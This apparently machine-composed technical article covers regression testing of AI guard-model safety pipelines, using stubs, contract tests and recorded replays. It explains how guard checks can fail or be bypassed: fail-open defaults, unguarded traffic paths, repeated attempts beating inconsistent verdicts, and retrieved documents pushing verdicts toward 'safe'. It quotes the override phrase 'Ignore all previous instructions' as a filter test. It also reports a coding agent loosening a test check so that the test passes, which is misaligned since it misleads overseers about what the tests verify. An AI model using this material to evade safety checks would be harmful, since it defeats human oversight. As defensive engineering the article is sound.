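# Regression testing of safety pipelines built around a nondeterministic guard model

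## The guard pipeline and the ways it can get worse

Regression testing means rerunning a fixed set of tests after every change to a program to find out whether something that used to work has stopped working. It assumes that the same input always gives the same output, so a different output means that somebody broke something. Guard models, which are AI models that judge whether a text or an action is safe, break that assumption. Companies use them to block harmful requests to chatbots and agents, and harmful answers from them. Many guard models are language models and can return different judgments on the same text from one run to the next, for reasons such as random sampling and small numerical differences that depend on how busy the server is.

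A guard model works within a guard pipeline, which also includes the prompt or policy text, the code that calls the model, the parser that reads its output, the score threshold, the action that follows, the error handling and the logging. Users see only the pipeline's verdict, which is to block or to pass. A miss is a harmful case that the pipeline passes, and a false alarm is a harmless case that it blocks. A regression is any change after which the pipeline protects less well, or blocks more harmless traffic, than before.

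### One request, from arrival to log entry

Suppose a customer types a question into a company's support assistant. In the input check, the pipeline wraps the question in the guard's instructions and sends it to the guard model. If the verdict is a pass, the question goes to the protected model, which writes an answer. In the output check, the pipeline sends that answer, often with the question, to the same guard model or another one. In both checks, the pipeline parses the guard model's raw output and, if it is a score, compares it with a threshold. The pipeline then acts on the verdict and writes a log entry.

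The order of these steps can vary. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library describes a preflight stage that runs before the protected model, an input stage that runs in parallel with it, and an output stage that runs on the finished text. Running the input stage in parallel saves time, but the protected model is already running when the verdict arrives. Streaming creates a similar problem on the output side. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the Azure OpenAI service sends segments of a streamed answer to the user as they are completed and stops when the filter detects something, so the user may already have read the beginning.

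Detection and action are also separate settings. Microsoft defines a guardrail control by the risk to detect, the point at which to scan for it, and the response to take. Mend's *Enforcement*, the manual page of another guard library, describes a default setting that reports violations without blocking them. A pipeline can therefore let violations through even if its guard model is always right.

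Uber runs a pipeline of this kind around its customer-facing agents. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes an input check, the agent, and an output check, with one open-weight language model (Qwen3-30B-A3B) performing both checks. Each agent has its own written lists of allowed and blocked intents, which together with the shared instructions make up about 93% of the tokens that the guard model reads. The model outputs a single token, allow or block. Uber compresses the model to 8-bit numbers and caps the input at 4,096 tokens, and the 2.1% of production prompts that exceed the cap never reach the model. For every interaction, the pipeline logs the decision, the agent, the boundary evaluated, the policy version, the latency and the final outcome. The paper reports production rates below 1% for false alarms and below 2% for misses. On its own benchmark, deliberately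 filled with hard cases, the rates were 3.6% and 4.7%.

### What the guard model returns

Uber's guard returns a label. Other guards return a score, or written reasoning that ends with a verdict. The type of output determines what a test can observe.

A score comes from the probabilities inside the model. In the open-source platform that Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, present, the guard model's first output token can be "safe" or "unsafe". The model assigns each a raw value *z*, and the pipeline computes

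p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe)).

A score guard blocks when p(unsafe) reaches the threshold. If an update lowers an unsafe prompt's score from 0.90 to 0.55, still above the threshold, the verdict stays correct, but a test that records the score will show the drop and give early warning. Some pipelines build the score from two models in series. United Nations University's *From 'Catching Bad Words' to 'Understanding Bad Intent'* summarises how Anthropic's newer classifiers do this. A detector that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, and the final score weights the two at 55% and 45%.

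A label guard outputs text such as "Safety: Safe", the format that Wang and Li cite for Qwen3Guard, a family of open guard models. The pipeline has no threshold to adjust, and a test can't detect a shift in the guard's behavior until the label changes.

The reasoning guard is the newest of these. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two models that read a policy supplied by the user, reason about the text in writing, and then label it. The parser has to find the verdict in that output. Mozilla.ai's wrapper, documented on the page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, appends an instruction to end the reply with VIOLATION or SAFE. *SentGuard* (2026) puts the answer before the evidence so that the pipeline can act before the explanation is complete. Reasoning guards can also expose a confidence value, but it may be of little use for setting a threshold. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to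 Reason?* (2026) found that the confidence values of the reasoning guard it tested clustered at the extremes, and that a label-only guard caught far more harmful cases when both had to keep false alarms very low.

### An example guard

For example, a guard might return a score between 0 and 1 and block at 0.5 or above. Its team keeps a test set of 400 harmful prompts and 2,000 harmless ones. The guard blocks 380 of the harmful prompts (95%), misses the other 20, and wrongly blocks 40 of the harmless ones (2%).

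Live traffic is very different from that test set. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a million requests contain 1,000 harmful ones, of which the guard blocks 950, and 999,000 harmless ones, of which it blocks 19,980. The block rate is 2.09%. If the guard stopped catching any harmful requests but its false alarms stayed the same, the block rate would fall to 2.00%, and nobody would notice the change on most dashboards. Pal and colleagues point out that allow and block rates can help identify examples worth investigating but can't be used to estimate error rates, which requires cases with known correct answers.

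### Eight failure classes

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) sorts production failures of AI systems into six classes by the layer at fault, so that each failure goes to the team that owns the layer. Of 36 incidents Bajaj could trace to public records, 53% were silent, meaning no monitoring flagged them. Few of those incidents involved a guard model (one was a lawyer's brief with invented citations), so the percentage does not carry over to guard pipelines. For testing, sorting failures by what changed is more useful, because the type of change determines which tests could detect the failure. These changes fall into eight classes.

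*Faults in the surrounding code* (class 1) leave the guard model unchanged but corrupt its input or mishandle its output. Input faults usually involve formatting. The model card for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* warns that the model will not work correctly outside the message format it was trained on. On the output side, the parser can fail in many ways. *SentGuard* allows three answers (safe, uncertain, unsafe), and a parser that blocks only on "unsafe" lets every "uncertain" pass. *DynaGuard* (2025) reports guard answers that included the field for the user's message but not the field for the response. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, once read the verdict one position too early and got a block rate of zero for a guard that blocks almost everything. The threshold can also be set wrongly. Wang and Li assign 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 to "low", "medium" and "high",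 but they also describe high sensitivity as acting on weaker signals, which calls for a low threshold. An engineer who sets "high" to make the guard stricter could easily make it laxer.

A closely related class is *wrong handling of errors and timeouts* (class 2). When the guard call fails, there is no verdict, and the pipeline must either let the request through (fail open) or block it (fail closed). Failing open is a common default. Microsoft states that if Azure's filter is down or too slow, the request completes unfiltered with an ordinary success code, and the only trace is an error object inside the response. In OpenAI's Guardrails library, a guard that fails to execute counts as not triggered unless the developer turns on strict mode; the documentation calls this default "fail-safe". The sample code in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* blocks only if a field of the guard's output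 equals true, so a missing output also lets the request through, although the same page advises failing closed for cybersecurity work. If 1% of calls time out, failing open lowers the example guard's catch rate from 95% to about 94%, while failing closed raises its false alarm rate from 2% to about 3%.

Class 3 is *a guard switched off or never called on some traffic path*, where a traffic path is one route by which requests reach the protected model. On Azure, a team that creates a guardrail must still assign it to a model deployment, and can choose whether it blocks content or only annotates it. The Azure filter does not cover audio models such as Whisper. In OpenAI's agent toolkit, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer, so the agents between them run unchecked unless somebody attaches guards to their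 tools. Some paths are unguarded on purpose, which makes accidental gaps harder to spot. For example, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes manually vetted users whose access bypasses the blocking classifiers. Averages are also misleading here. With 5% of traffic unguarded, the example guard would still catch about 90% of harmful requests if attackers spread them evenly across paths, but attackers who find the open path will concentrate their requests there.

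*A worse prompt or policy text* (class 4) can cause a regression without any change to the code or model. In Uber's benchmark, which used the same classifier throughout, a generic description of the agent gave a miss rate of 25.0%. A list of allowed intents lowered it to 9.9%, and one round of rewording lowered it to 4.7%. A list of blocked intents on its own gave 49.0%. Combining the blocked list with the reworded allowed list reduced misses further but raised false alarms from 3.6% to 8.2%. An edit that reduces misses can therefore increase false alarms, and a test set made only of attacks would score it as an improvement.

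In *model drift* (class 5), the guard model's behaviour changes over time without the team making or noticing the change, typically because a provider updates a hosted model. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, notes that such updates can alter a product's behaviour with no visible change in its code, which also means nothing prompts anyone to run the tests. According to Bajaj, error monitoring does not help because a drifted model still answers promptly and in the right format.

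*Serving faults such as truncation, compression or bad kernels* (class 6) arise between the model's weights and its output. Truncation cuts off the end of a long input, possibly the harmful part. Compression stores the weights in fewer bits. A kernel is a low-level routine that does the arithmetic on the graphics chip, and a faulty one returns slightly or badly wrong numbers. Even a small loss from compression can matter a lot for a guard that is already good, though the reported averages usually look reassuring. Wang and Li, for example, report that their compressed guard keeps over 98% of its benchmark accuracy. If the example guard kept 98% of its catch rate, it would block about 372 of the 400 harmful prompts instead of 380, and misses would rise by 40%, from 20 to 28.

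*More variable verdicts with the same average* (class 7) do not show up in a summary score. Suppose the old version of the example guard blocks the same 380 of 400 prompts on every run, while the new version always blocks 360 and blocks each of the other 40 half the time. Both average 95%. An attacker who may send each prompt three times gets past the old version with 20 prompts and past the new one with about 35. This is because a prompt that is blocked half the time gets through at least once in three tries with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) treats the same problem in models that judge whether videos are physically possible. It runs each test pair under four settings and separates consistent passes from passes that depend on the setting, because a difference in accuracy can conceal movement between these groups. Some guards vary more than others. In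 the repeated runs of *DynaGuard*, the F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms, out of 100) had a standard deviation of at most 1.8 points on any benchmark for one guard, GuardReasoner-8B, and of 5 to 12 points for another, ShieldGemma.

Finally, *a change in the traffic itself* (class 8) can make an unchanged pipeline worse. Attackers invent new phrasings, and the company's own product team can unintentionally cause the same problem by changing what the guard reads. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) examined the effect of adding retrieved documents to the guard's input. With five harmless documents added, input guards changed their verdict on about 14% of safe queries on average, and at a comparable rate on unsafe ones. The harmless documents pushed verdicts towards "safe". A team that watches only its false alarms would see them fall and might conclude that the guard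 had improved.

### Why exact assertions fail

The obvious way to test for all this is with an ordinary regression suite. The team picks 200 prompts that the guard handles correctly and writes an assertion for each that it must be blocked or allowed. The suite passes only if all 200 assertions hold.

Suppose that nothing is wrong, but each case flips, that is, gets a different verdict on an identical input, in 1% of runs. If the flips are independent, the chance that none of the 200 cases flips is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so about 87% of suite runs show at least one failure. A 1% flip rate is plausible, given that *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 2.5% of text verdicts changed when a reasoning guard resampled its chain of reasoning. The result is similar if the flips are concentrated in a few cases. If ten cases flip 20% of the time and the other 190 never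 do, the average is still 1%, and 89% of runs show a failure. The figure would be lower if flips clustered by run, with many in one run and none in the next.

An exact assertion is a poor form of test for a nondeterministic guard model, because one output can't show the whole distribution. Zhou points out that correct behaviour in machine-learning systems is often statistical, with no single expected value to assert.

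People learn to ignore a suite that fails six days out of seven. Somebody may mark the noisy cases as known failures or disable them, but these tend to be the cases near the threshold, where a real regression would show first. Or the team may configure the test runner to try each case up to three times and accept a single pass. A case with a 1% flip rate fails three times in a row once in a million, so retries reduce false test failures from 87% of suite runs to about 0.02%.

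With retries, the test checks only whether the guard can block a prompt at least once in three attempts, whereas an attacker needs the guard to fail only once. If the guard used to block a harmful prompt almost always and now blocks it half the time, the test still passes in 87.5% of runs. If the guard blocks the prompt only one time in five, the test passes in 49% of runs. Requiring every case to pass all three attempts would expose a prompt blocked half the time in 87.5% of runs, but it would also fail a healthy suite 99.8% of the time.

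Many teams conclude that their test suite should not call the live model. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) makes it a design rule that regression gates, the checks a change must pass before release, should be deterministic and should not depend on a live model call. It adds that a gate cannot check a field it leaves out. In a guard pipeline, a gate that follows this rule therefore cannot check the guard model's current judgment.

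## Replacing the guard model with a stub

A team can replace the live model in its regression tests with a stub, which returns answers the test's author wrote in advance. These answers don't change between runs, so a failing test means that somebody broke the code. The stub also answers instantly and costs nothing to call, so the team can run the tests after every edit.

Meszaros (2007), in *Test Double Patterns*, describes the procedure. The author writes a component with the same interface as the real one, gives it the answer the test needs, and installs it before running the code. For the example guard, which blocks at a score of 0.5 or above, a test in Python could look like this:

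```
def stub_guard(text):
    return '{"score": 0.50}'

assert check_input("any text", guard=stub_guard) == "block"
```

Here `check_input` is the production code, with its real parser and threshold, and the stub replaces only the model. Engineers at BMW and Amazon Web Services test whole agents in the same way in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026). They return preset answers through the language model's usual interface, log each step the agent takes, and use automated assertions to compare those steps with the expected ones. In a guard pipeline, such an assertion could require that the guard call comes before the call to the protected model.

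### Stubs, mocks and fakes

Martin Fowler's essay *Mocks Aren't Stubs* (2007) adopts Meszaros's term "test double" for any stand-in, though programmers often call them all mocks. A stub returns canned answers, and the test usually checks the result. A mock also specifies how the code should call it, and the test fails if the calls don't match. A fake is a working but simplified version, such as an in-memory database.

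The choice between a stub and a mock of the guard affects which bugs a test can find. Suppose the pipeline cuts every prompt to its first 500 characters before calling the guard. A stub returns 0.93 whatever it receives, so the test passes, but a mock that checks for the full prompt fails the test. A mock that checks for exactly one call also exposes a pipeline that skips the guard, or calls it three times per request and exhausts its quota.

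A keyword filter can serve as a fake guard. It gives different verdicts for different texts, which is useful in a demonstration, but those verdicts can differ greatly from the real guard's. A 2026 Red Hat tutorial on configuring guards locally starts with such a filter, which blocks "Ignore all previous instructions" but lets through the same sentence with an accent on one letter. A much longer pattern list let through all four of the tutorial's subtler attacks and blocked all four of its tricky harmless prompts, including a question about a laptop's recovery mode. A small trained classifier with a threshold of 0.5 then got 12 of 13 prompts right. A team that tested with the keyword filter and deployed the classifier would have learned very little about the classifier's verdicts.

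### Nine answers worth testing

To judge whether the pipeline handled an answer correctly, the team needs a written rule for each kind of answer, including the broken ones. Park, Kim and Shim (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, publish such rules for a guard that screens developers' prompts to coding agents for passwords, personal data and company secrets. PolicyGuard fails closed in four situations:

- the guard model does not answer within a time limit, by default 10 seconds;
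- the answer is not valid JSON (a standard text format for structured data) or contains no recognised decision;
- the call fails because of a network, authentication or service error;
- the decision has an unknown value.

The table applies these rules to the example guard.

| The stub returns | Correct behaviour | Bug that the test would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.49 | Pass | The code rounds to one decimal place first, so 0.49 becomes 0.5 and blocks |
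| Score 0.50 | Block | The code blocks only above 0.5 |
| Score 0.51 | Block | The code loads the wrong threshold, such as 0.7 |
| Empty text | Block and log a guard error | The code reads "no answer" as "no violation" |
| Invalid JSON, such as an answer cut off halfway | Block and log a parsing error | The error handler catches the exception and lets the request continue |
| The label "uncertain" instead of a score | Block and log an unknown label | The code blocks only on the exact label "unsafe" |
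| A refusal, such as "I can't help with that" | Block and log a refusal | The parser searches for "unsafe", finds nothing and passes the request |
| No answer within 10 seconds | Block at 10 seconds | The code has no time limit, or releases the protected model's answer while it waits |
| A rate-limit error | Block, after at most a retry that fits within the 10 seconds | The code retries forever, or counts a failed guard as one that found nothing |

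Meszaros calls a stub that returns valid answers a Responder and one that injects errors a Saboteur. The Saboteur rows are the most valuable because a team can't easily make a live provider time out or send half an answer on demand. The refusal row needs particular care because a general language model is most likely to refuse when the text is most harmful, so a pipeline that treats a refusal as a pass lets the worst requests through.

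A tenth case is a score of NaN, the "not a number" value that faulty arithmetic produces. In most programming languages the comparison NaN ≥ 0.5 is false, so a pipeline that blocks only when the comparison is true will pass the request.

Eight of the nine rows expect a block, so a pipeline that blocked every request would fail only the first row. The team should therefore add more answers that ought to pass. The tests should also check the log entry, since the user sees the same block whether the code crashed or the guard judged the request harmful.

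### What failing closed costs

Park and colleagues designed their pipeline to fail closed because a leaked secret cannot be taken back, whereas a false alarm only inconveniences a developer. In their final test, however, the guard model returned valid JSON for only 834 of the 927 prompts. The evaluation used a fallback parser to recover decisions from the other 93 answers, and the false alarm rate was 3.0%. Under a literal reading of the rule on invalid JSON, the pipeline would have blocked all 93 prompts. If malformed answers were equally common for harmless and sensitive prompts, the false alarm rate would have been about 13%.

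The fallback parser prevents most of those false alarms, but it adds code that can fail. A stub could return a malformed answer whose explanation mentions ALLOW before the decision, BLOCK, to check that the parser doesn't take the first word it recognises.

An outage does far more harm. Suppose the example guard's million requests arrive evenly over a day and the guard is down for an hour. Failing closed blocks about 41,600 harmless requests. Failing open lets through about 42 harmful ones, of which a working guard would have stopped about 40. Failing closed therefore blocks roughly a thousand harmless requests for each harmful one it stops, unless attackers notice the outage and send more harmful requests. That may be acceptable for a system that handles dangerous biology and excessive for a shop's support assistant. A stub test can check that the pipeline follows the team's decision, but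 it can't show which policy is better.

### What a stub hides

Stubbed tests don't call the guard model, so they still pass if the team replaces it with a much worse one. Park and colleagues ran the same policy text on four models. The pipeline blocked 96.5% of the 368 prompts it should have blocked with gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, but 64.1% with Llama 3.1 8B. False alarms rose from 3.0% to 14.7%.

The tests also pass if nobody connects the guard in production. Meszaros warns that a test with a stub runs the software in a different configuration from the one users get. The test installs the stub itself, so it can't reveal that the production configuration has no guard. The stub could also end up running in production. Some programs use a "testing" switch in the production code to choose between the stub and the real component, and with the wrong setting, real users would get a stub that always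 returns "safe".

Tests that use a stub also miss changes in the provider's output format. If the provider renames the field `score` to `risk_score`, the stub keeps sending the old name and every test passes, but in production the parser fails on every answer. Users will complain within minutes if the pipeline fails closed, because it then blocks everything, but perhaps nobody will complain if it fails open and lets everything through.

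Model drift is harder to notice because nothing breaks. Suppose that in March a developer sends the live guard a request for a phishing email that imitates a bank. The guard returns 0.93, and the developer writes a test called "blocks phishing request" with a stub that returns 0.93. In June the provider updates the model, and the live guard gives the same request 0.31, so the pipeline lets it through. In July another developer changes the logging code and runs the suite. The stub still returns 0.93, so the pipeline blocks the request and the test passes. The test would pass with any prompt, because the stub ignores the text. "Blocks when the guard returns 0.93" would be a more accurate name, and it would stop people from counting the test as evidence about phishing.

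### Two studies of mocking

Coding agents now write many of these tests, and two studies from 2026 examine how they use test doubles, though neither concerns guard models. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) analysed 1.25 million commits (saved code changes) that developers and agents made to 2,168 software repositories in 2025. They called every kind of test double a "mock" and detected mocks by looking for words such as "stub" or "fake" in names within the code. Of the commits in which agents changed tests, 36% added mocks, compared with 26% of those made without an agent.

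Part of that gap comes from differences between projects. When Hora and Robbes compared agents with non-agents within the same repository, the effect was negligible where agents were less active and small where they were very active (medians of 36% and 28%). The study counted mocks but did not measure whether the tests missed more bugs, so it does not establish that the tests are over-mocked. The repository with the most agent commits that added mocks was promptfoo, a tool for testing applications built on language models, where they made up 148 of the agents' 232 test commits.

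The other study tested whether generated mocks behave as they should. Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Executable but Unfaithful*, built a benchmark of 165 tasks from real Java and Python projects. They removed the mocks, stubs and call checks from validated test suites, then asked six language models and three coding agents to write them again. Agents were good at producing tests that run. The same model passed 44% of the Java tests on its own and 71% to 89% as an agent that could run the tests and repair its code.

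The repaired tests often failed to match the originals. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, the agents' stubs averaged 69 on Java and 49 on Python. Models without an agent's tools averaged 68 on Python. In both languages, the stubs' return values were the weakest part. Ning and colleagues explain that a model can read the name of the called function in the code under test, but the right return value usually isn't there. A guard would present the same difficulty, because the pipeline's code shows which function calls the guard but not what the provider sends when it refuses or runs out of capacity.

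They also planted faults that the original tests caught through their call checks. On average, the generated tests caught 71% of these faults in Java and 86% in Python. In one case, the original test required exactly two calls to a function. The agent first wrote a check for one call, which failed. It then loosened the check to "at least once", which passed but could not detect a third call.

These scores probably overstate the problem somewhat. The researchers hid the real components' code from the agents and scored by exact match against one reference, so a different but valid stub counted as wrong. But a team that uses a hosted guard can't read its code either, and the loosened check would count as a failure under any scoring method. A person should review the stub's answers against the provider's documentation or real replies, because a passing test doesn't show that they are correct.

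### Contract tests

A stub is meant for testing the code around the model, and it does that well. Kohl and colleagues argue that tests of a complete agent are expensive, hard to automate and poor at locating the cause of a failure. Tests of a complete guard pipeline have the same problems. Meszaros says that a test must not replace the part it is supposed to verify, and that at least one test should run without the stub. The nine tests in the table meet the first condition, but the phishing test does not under its original name.

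A team can check the stub with a contract test, which calls the real service and compares its answers with the assumptions built into the stub. Fowler's *Contract Test* (2011) recommends running these tests separately from the normal suite, at the pace the service changes, often once a day. A failure need not stop a release, but the team should then update the stub and probably the code. For the example guard, a contract test would send a few prompts and check that the production parser finds a score between 0 and 1 in each reply. It could also send an invalid password to show what a real authentication error looks like.

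Error answers need this check most, because people writing stubs tend to invent them. The Code Whisperer's *Abstract Test Cases 20 Years Later* describes "semantic drift" between the two sets of tests, in which every small test passes but the software fails because one side returns an empty value where the other expects an error. Azure's filter could easily cause this because it reports its own outage inside an ordinary success response. If a team's stub raises an exception for an outage, the team tests an exception that the filter never raises in that case and leaves the real response untested. The Code Whisperer knows of no proven automatic remedy and relies on people to check that each stubbed answer matches an expected result.

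A contract test calls a live model, so exact assertions become unreliable again. At PolicyGuard's rate of malformed answers, a test that required valid JSON from 20 calls in a row would fail 88% of the time even if nothing was wrong. A better test runs the production parser, including any fallback, and counts how often it finds no decision.

Even a reliable contract test checks only the format of the guard's answer, not its judgment. *Contract Test* makes the same distinction for ordinary services, where the data may change but the format must stay the same. In the phishing example, the live guard's score of 0.31 is as well-formed as 0.93, so the contract test would pass too.

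## Replaying recorded outputs

In the phishing example, a developer copied the live guard's score of 0.93 into a stub by hand. A recording tool does this automatically and keeps the whole reply. The first run of a test calls the live guard, and later runs use the stored reply instead.

OGX's *Record-Replay System* describes how recording and replay work in OGX, an open-source server for AI applications that shares its code base with the Llama Stack project. In record mode, the system intercepts the request and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the request changes. It then makes the real call, saves the request and response in a file, and returns the response to the test. In replay mode, the system computes the hash again and returns the response stored under it, or raises an error if there is none.

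VCR.py is a Python library that records web requests of any kind, and VCR.py's *Usage* lists four modes:

- `once`, the default, records if no file exists yet; after that it replays, and raises an error for any new request;
- `none` only replays, and raises an error for any new request;
- `new_episodes` replays what it has and records whatever is new;
- `all` ignores the stored answers and records everything again.

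For an automated regression suite, `none` is the safest record mode. Under `new_episodes`, if a prompt changes, the tool calls the live guard and stores the new answer, and the developer may never notice that the test is no longer a replay.

### The matching key

The matching key is the set of details that must match before the tool treats a new request as a stored one. For a guard model, it should include the model name, the full prompt with its policy text, and parameters such as temperature. *Caching*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, Inspect, lists all of these, plus the server address, the available tools and the repetition number.

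A strict key stops matching after any edit to the prompt. OGX treats a request as new if the prompt has an extra line break at the end or the temperature is 0.7000001 instead of 0.7. Every guard request contains the policy text, so correcting one comma in the policy invalidates all 2,400 recordings of the example guard's test set. This is inconvenient, but the guard gave the old answers under the old policy, and rewording can change a guard's answers. In Uber's benchmark, one round of rewording halved the miss rate.

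Strict keys also fail when a date, random ID or retrieved document in the prompt changes. Holding these constant prevents the failure. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, recommend freezing or replaying the whole context the model receives, including retrieved text, memory and policies. For random IDs, VCR.py's *Advanced Features* describes storing a seed with the recording so the test generates the same ID on replay.

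A loose key has the opposite fault, because it returns a recorded response to a request that the pipeline no longer sends. According to VCR.py's *Configuration*, the library by default compares only the request method and URL, not the body. A pipeline normally sends all its guard requests to one URL, so any prompt matches any recording. If a bug sends the guard an empty string instead of the user's text, VCR.py still returns the stored 0.93, the pipeline blocks, and the test passes. Adding the body to the match settings prevents this.

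OGX's key includes the URL's path but not the server's name, so if a team moves its guard to a new server that runs a compressed copy under the same model name, the old recordings still match. Identical requests from different tests can also collide. Llama Stack's *Test Recording System* (2025) dealt with this by adding the test's identifier to the hash.

### What a recording adds to a stub

A backend team at Red Hat (2026) switched to recordings because its tests kept passing against hand-written mocks of Llama Stack while the real software changed several times a week. The tests now start a real Llama Stack server and replay only the language model's answers. A daily job runs them against the newest releases, first with the stored answers and, if that fails, with fresh ones from the live model. If the second run passes, the release is compatible and only the recordings are out of date,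 but if it also fails, the team has to change its code. The team reports that the job has so far caught every breaking change in development builds before it reached a stable release.

Recordings also preserve odd outputs that a stub's author might not think of. A recording of PolicyGuard's final test would contain all 93 malformed answers, each broken in a different way, while a stub's author might have imagined two or three. Some tools discard such answers, however. *Response Cache* documents a cache for model evaluations that rejects empty answers, which is sensible for computing benchmark scores but removes a case that a guard's parser has to handle. Recordings can also lose timing information. OGX's recorder collects a complete streamed answer before it passes on the first piece, so a replay can't show whether a slow verdict would have arrived after the user had read the text.

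How much a replayed test can catch depends on which parts of the pipeline still run. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) built six small agents, each with a recorded incident (in one, the agent mistook a dollar amount for a number of shares) and a corrected tool that blocks the unsafe action. They generated 192 variants of the corrected tools, each with one operator or constant changed. Tests that replayed the model's first answer but ran the tool live caught 51 of the variants. Tests that replayed everything, including the tool's result, caught none, because the changed code never ran.

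Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, fixes and tests together and simulated the models, so the 51 is weak evidence of detection rates elsewhere. The zero follows from the design and would hold anywhere. A guard test should therefore replay only the guard model's answer and run the real parser, threshold and action on it.

Of the 141 surviving variants, 110 made no difference on the recorded input. They included changes from > to ≥, which only a score exactly on the threshold can expose. Real guards rarely produce such a score, so the stub that returns 0.50 is still needed. The stubs for timeouts and rate limits are also still needed, at least with Chronicle, which doesn't yet reproduce recorded errors on replay.

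### Harmful text and personal data in stored files

A recorded guard call in Llama Stack's *Recording update from CI* includes the test's name, the model's name (a version of Llama Guard, Meta's open guard model) and the prompt, which contains the task and the conversation to judge. A folder of these recordings therefore contains harmful prompts and, if they came from production, customers' private messages. Developers usually commit recordings to the code repository, which copies them to every colleague's machine and keeps them in its history after somebody deletes them.

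The cleaning therefore has to happen before the tool writes the file, as in Chronicle. VCR.py can replace listed secrets with placeholders and restore them on loading, but it misses a secret inside a compressed response or in a different encoding. Workato's *Setting up VCR for your unit tests* shows another option, encrypting the recordings.

Redaction causes a problem when the guard's job is to detect personal data. If a script replaces a card number with "[CARD]", the file pairs the guard's answer with text the guard never judged. Using invented names and fake card numbers in the test prompts avoids this. For prompts too dangerous to keep in a repository, a team could store only the prompt's hash and the response. Replay would still work, but a reviewer could not see what the case was about. The response also needs checking, because a reasoning guard may quote the prompt in its explanation.

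### Moving a threshold on stored scores

Some changes can be tested without calling the guard again. Suppose the example guard's team wants to raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 and has stored the raw score for each of its 2,400 cases. It only has to count the scores between the two values. Say these belong to 12 harmful prompts and 18 harmless ones. At 0.6 the guard would then block 368 of the 400 harmful prompts (92%) instead of 380, and 22 of the 2,000 harmless ones (1.1%) instead of 40. At these rates, a million live requests with 1,000 harmful ones would produce 30 more misses and about 9,000 fewer false alarms than before.

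If the model and prompt are unchanged, replaying recorded scores with a new threshold gives an exact result for the recorded answers, because the threshold is applied only after the guard produces its score. Inspect's manual recommends caching for a similar purpose, so that developers can revise a scoring function without calling the model again. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) runs four of six types of agent test on recorded traces alone.

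Testing a new threshold on recorded outputs requires the raw scores at full precision. If a file contains only "block", the team can't tell how close the decision was, and rounding to one decimal place turns 0.57 into 0.6, which can put it on the wrong side of the new threshold. In a guard with two models in series, lowering the first detector's threshold sends more exchanges to the larger classifier. The additional exchanges have no stored score from that classifier, so the team has to make new calls.

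### One draw, frozen

A recording can't reflect later changes, such as a provider's update, a faulty kernel on a new server or a new style of attack. But calling the guard again doesn't reproduce the old run. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, calls a later rerun a new experiment because providers change their models.

A cache can return answers from an older model version even when its key includes the model name. Inspect's manual warns that many names are aliases, so "gpt-5.5" may refer to different versions over time while the key stays the same. With a dated name such as "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23", moving to a newer version changes the key and forces a new call.

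Recordings also hide variation in the guard's output. Suppose the guard misses a certain harmful prompt 30% of the time. The first recording is a block with probability 0.7, in which case the test passes on every run, and a miss with probability 0.3, in which case it fails on every run until someone intervenes. Neither result reflects the 30% miss rate. In practice, recordings are biased towards passing, because developers accept a recording that passes and repeat one that fails. With up to three attempts, the chance of recording a block is 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%.

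Storing several answers per case makes the variation visible. Five recordings of this prompt have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of including at least one miss, and ten have a 97% chance. Storing five answers for each of the 2,400 cases takes 12,000 calls, so a team might store extra answers only for cases that score near the threshold. Spreading the calls over several days also helps, since answers collected within one minute may all come from a server under the same load.

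Inspect includes the repetition number in the cache key, so each repetition gets its own stored answer. If a developer turns this off, every repetition reuses the same stored answer, and the guard appears perfectly consistent.

### Re-recording without approving a worse guard

Stored answers need an expiry date. Inspect's cached answers expire after one week by default, and the developer can set any period from seconds to years or turn expiry off. Expiry limits an answer's age but doesn't compare the new answer with the old one, so the cache can replace a correct block with a missed detection without anyone noticing.

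Scheduled re-recording makes that comparison possible. One of Llama Stack's workflows runs the tests against live models every Monday at 2 a.m. and, if they pass, submits the updated recordings as a code change for review. The Red Hat team re-records once or twice per sprint, typically when it changes its own interface. Re-recording also serves as a contract test, because it runs the parser on the provider's current format. On a weekly schedule, a provider's update can still go unnoticed for up to seven days, so some products also need a separate alarm on the live guard.

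Reviewing updated recordings is the weak point, because there can be too many changes to read line by line. One automatic commit, Llama Stack's *Recordings update from CI*, changed 306 files, including recordings of Llama Guard, with 38,358 lines added and 20,374 deleted. A useful diff lists the cases whose verdict changed, then those whose score changed a lot, and leaves out changes of wording. Zhou likewise recommends checking new outputs against earlier baselines for problems such as weakened refusals, without requiring identical text. The diff should also separate "changed" from "could not compare". NovaFabric returns a different exit code for each, which keeps automated checks from treating a missing baseline as a clean result.

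Some verdicts change between recordings only because the guard is nondeterministic. If 1% flip this way, each re-recording of 2,400 cases produces about 24 changed verdicts, and a reviewer who sees that many meaningless changes every week will soon approve them without looking. Calling the guard several more times on just the changed cases filters out many of the meaningless changes.

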